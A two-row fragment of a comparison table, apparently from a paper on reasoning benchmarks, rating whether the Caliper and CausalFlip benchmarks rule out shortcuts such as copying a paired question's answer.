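| Caliper | Not ruled out, since the answers and probabilities stay the same | Not ruled out | Largely removed, but sometimes along with necessary information |
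| CausalFlip | Copying the paired question's answer fails | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
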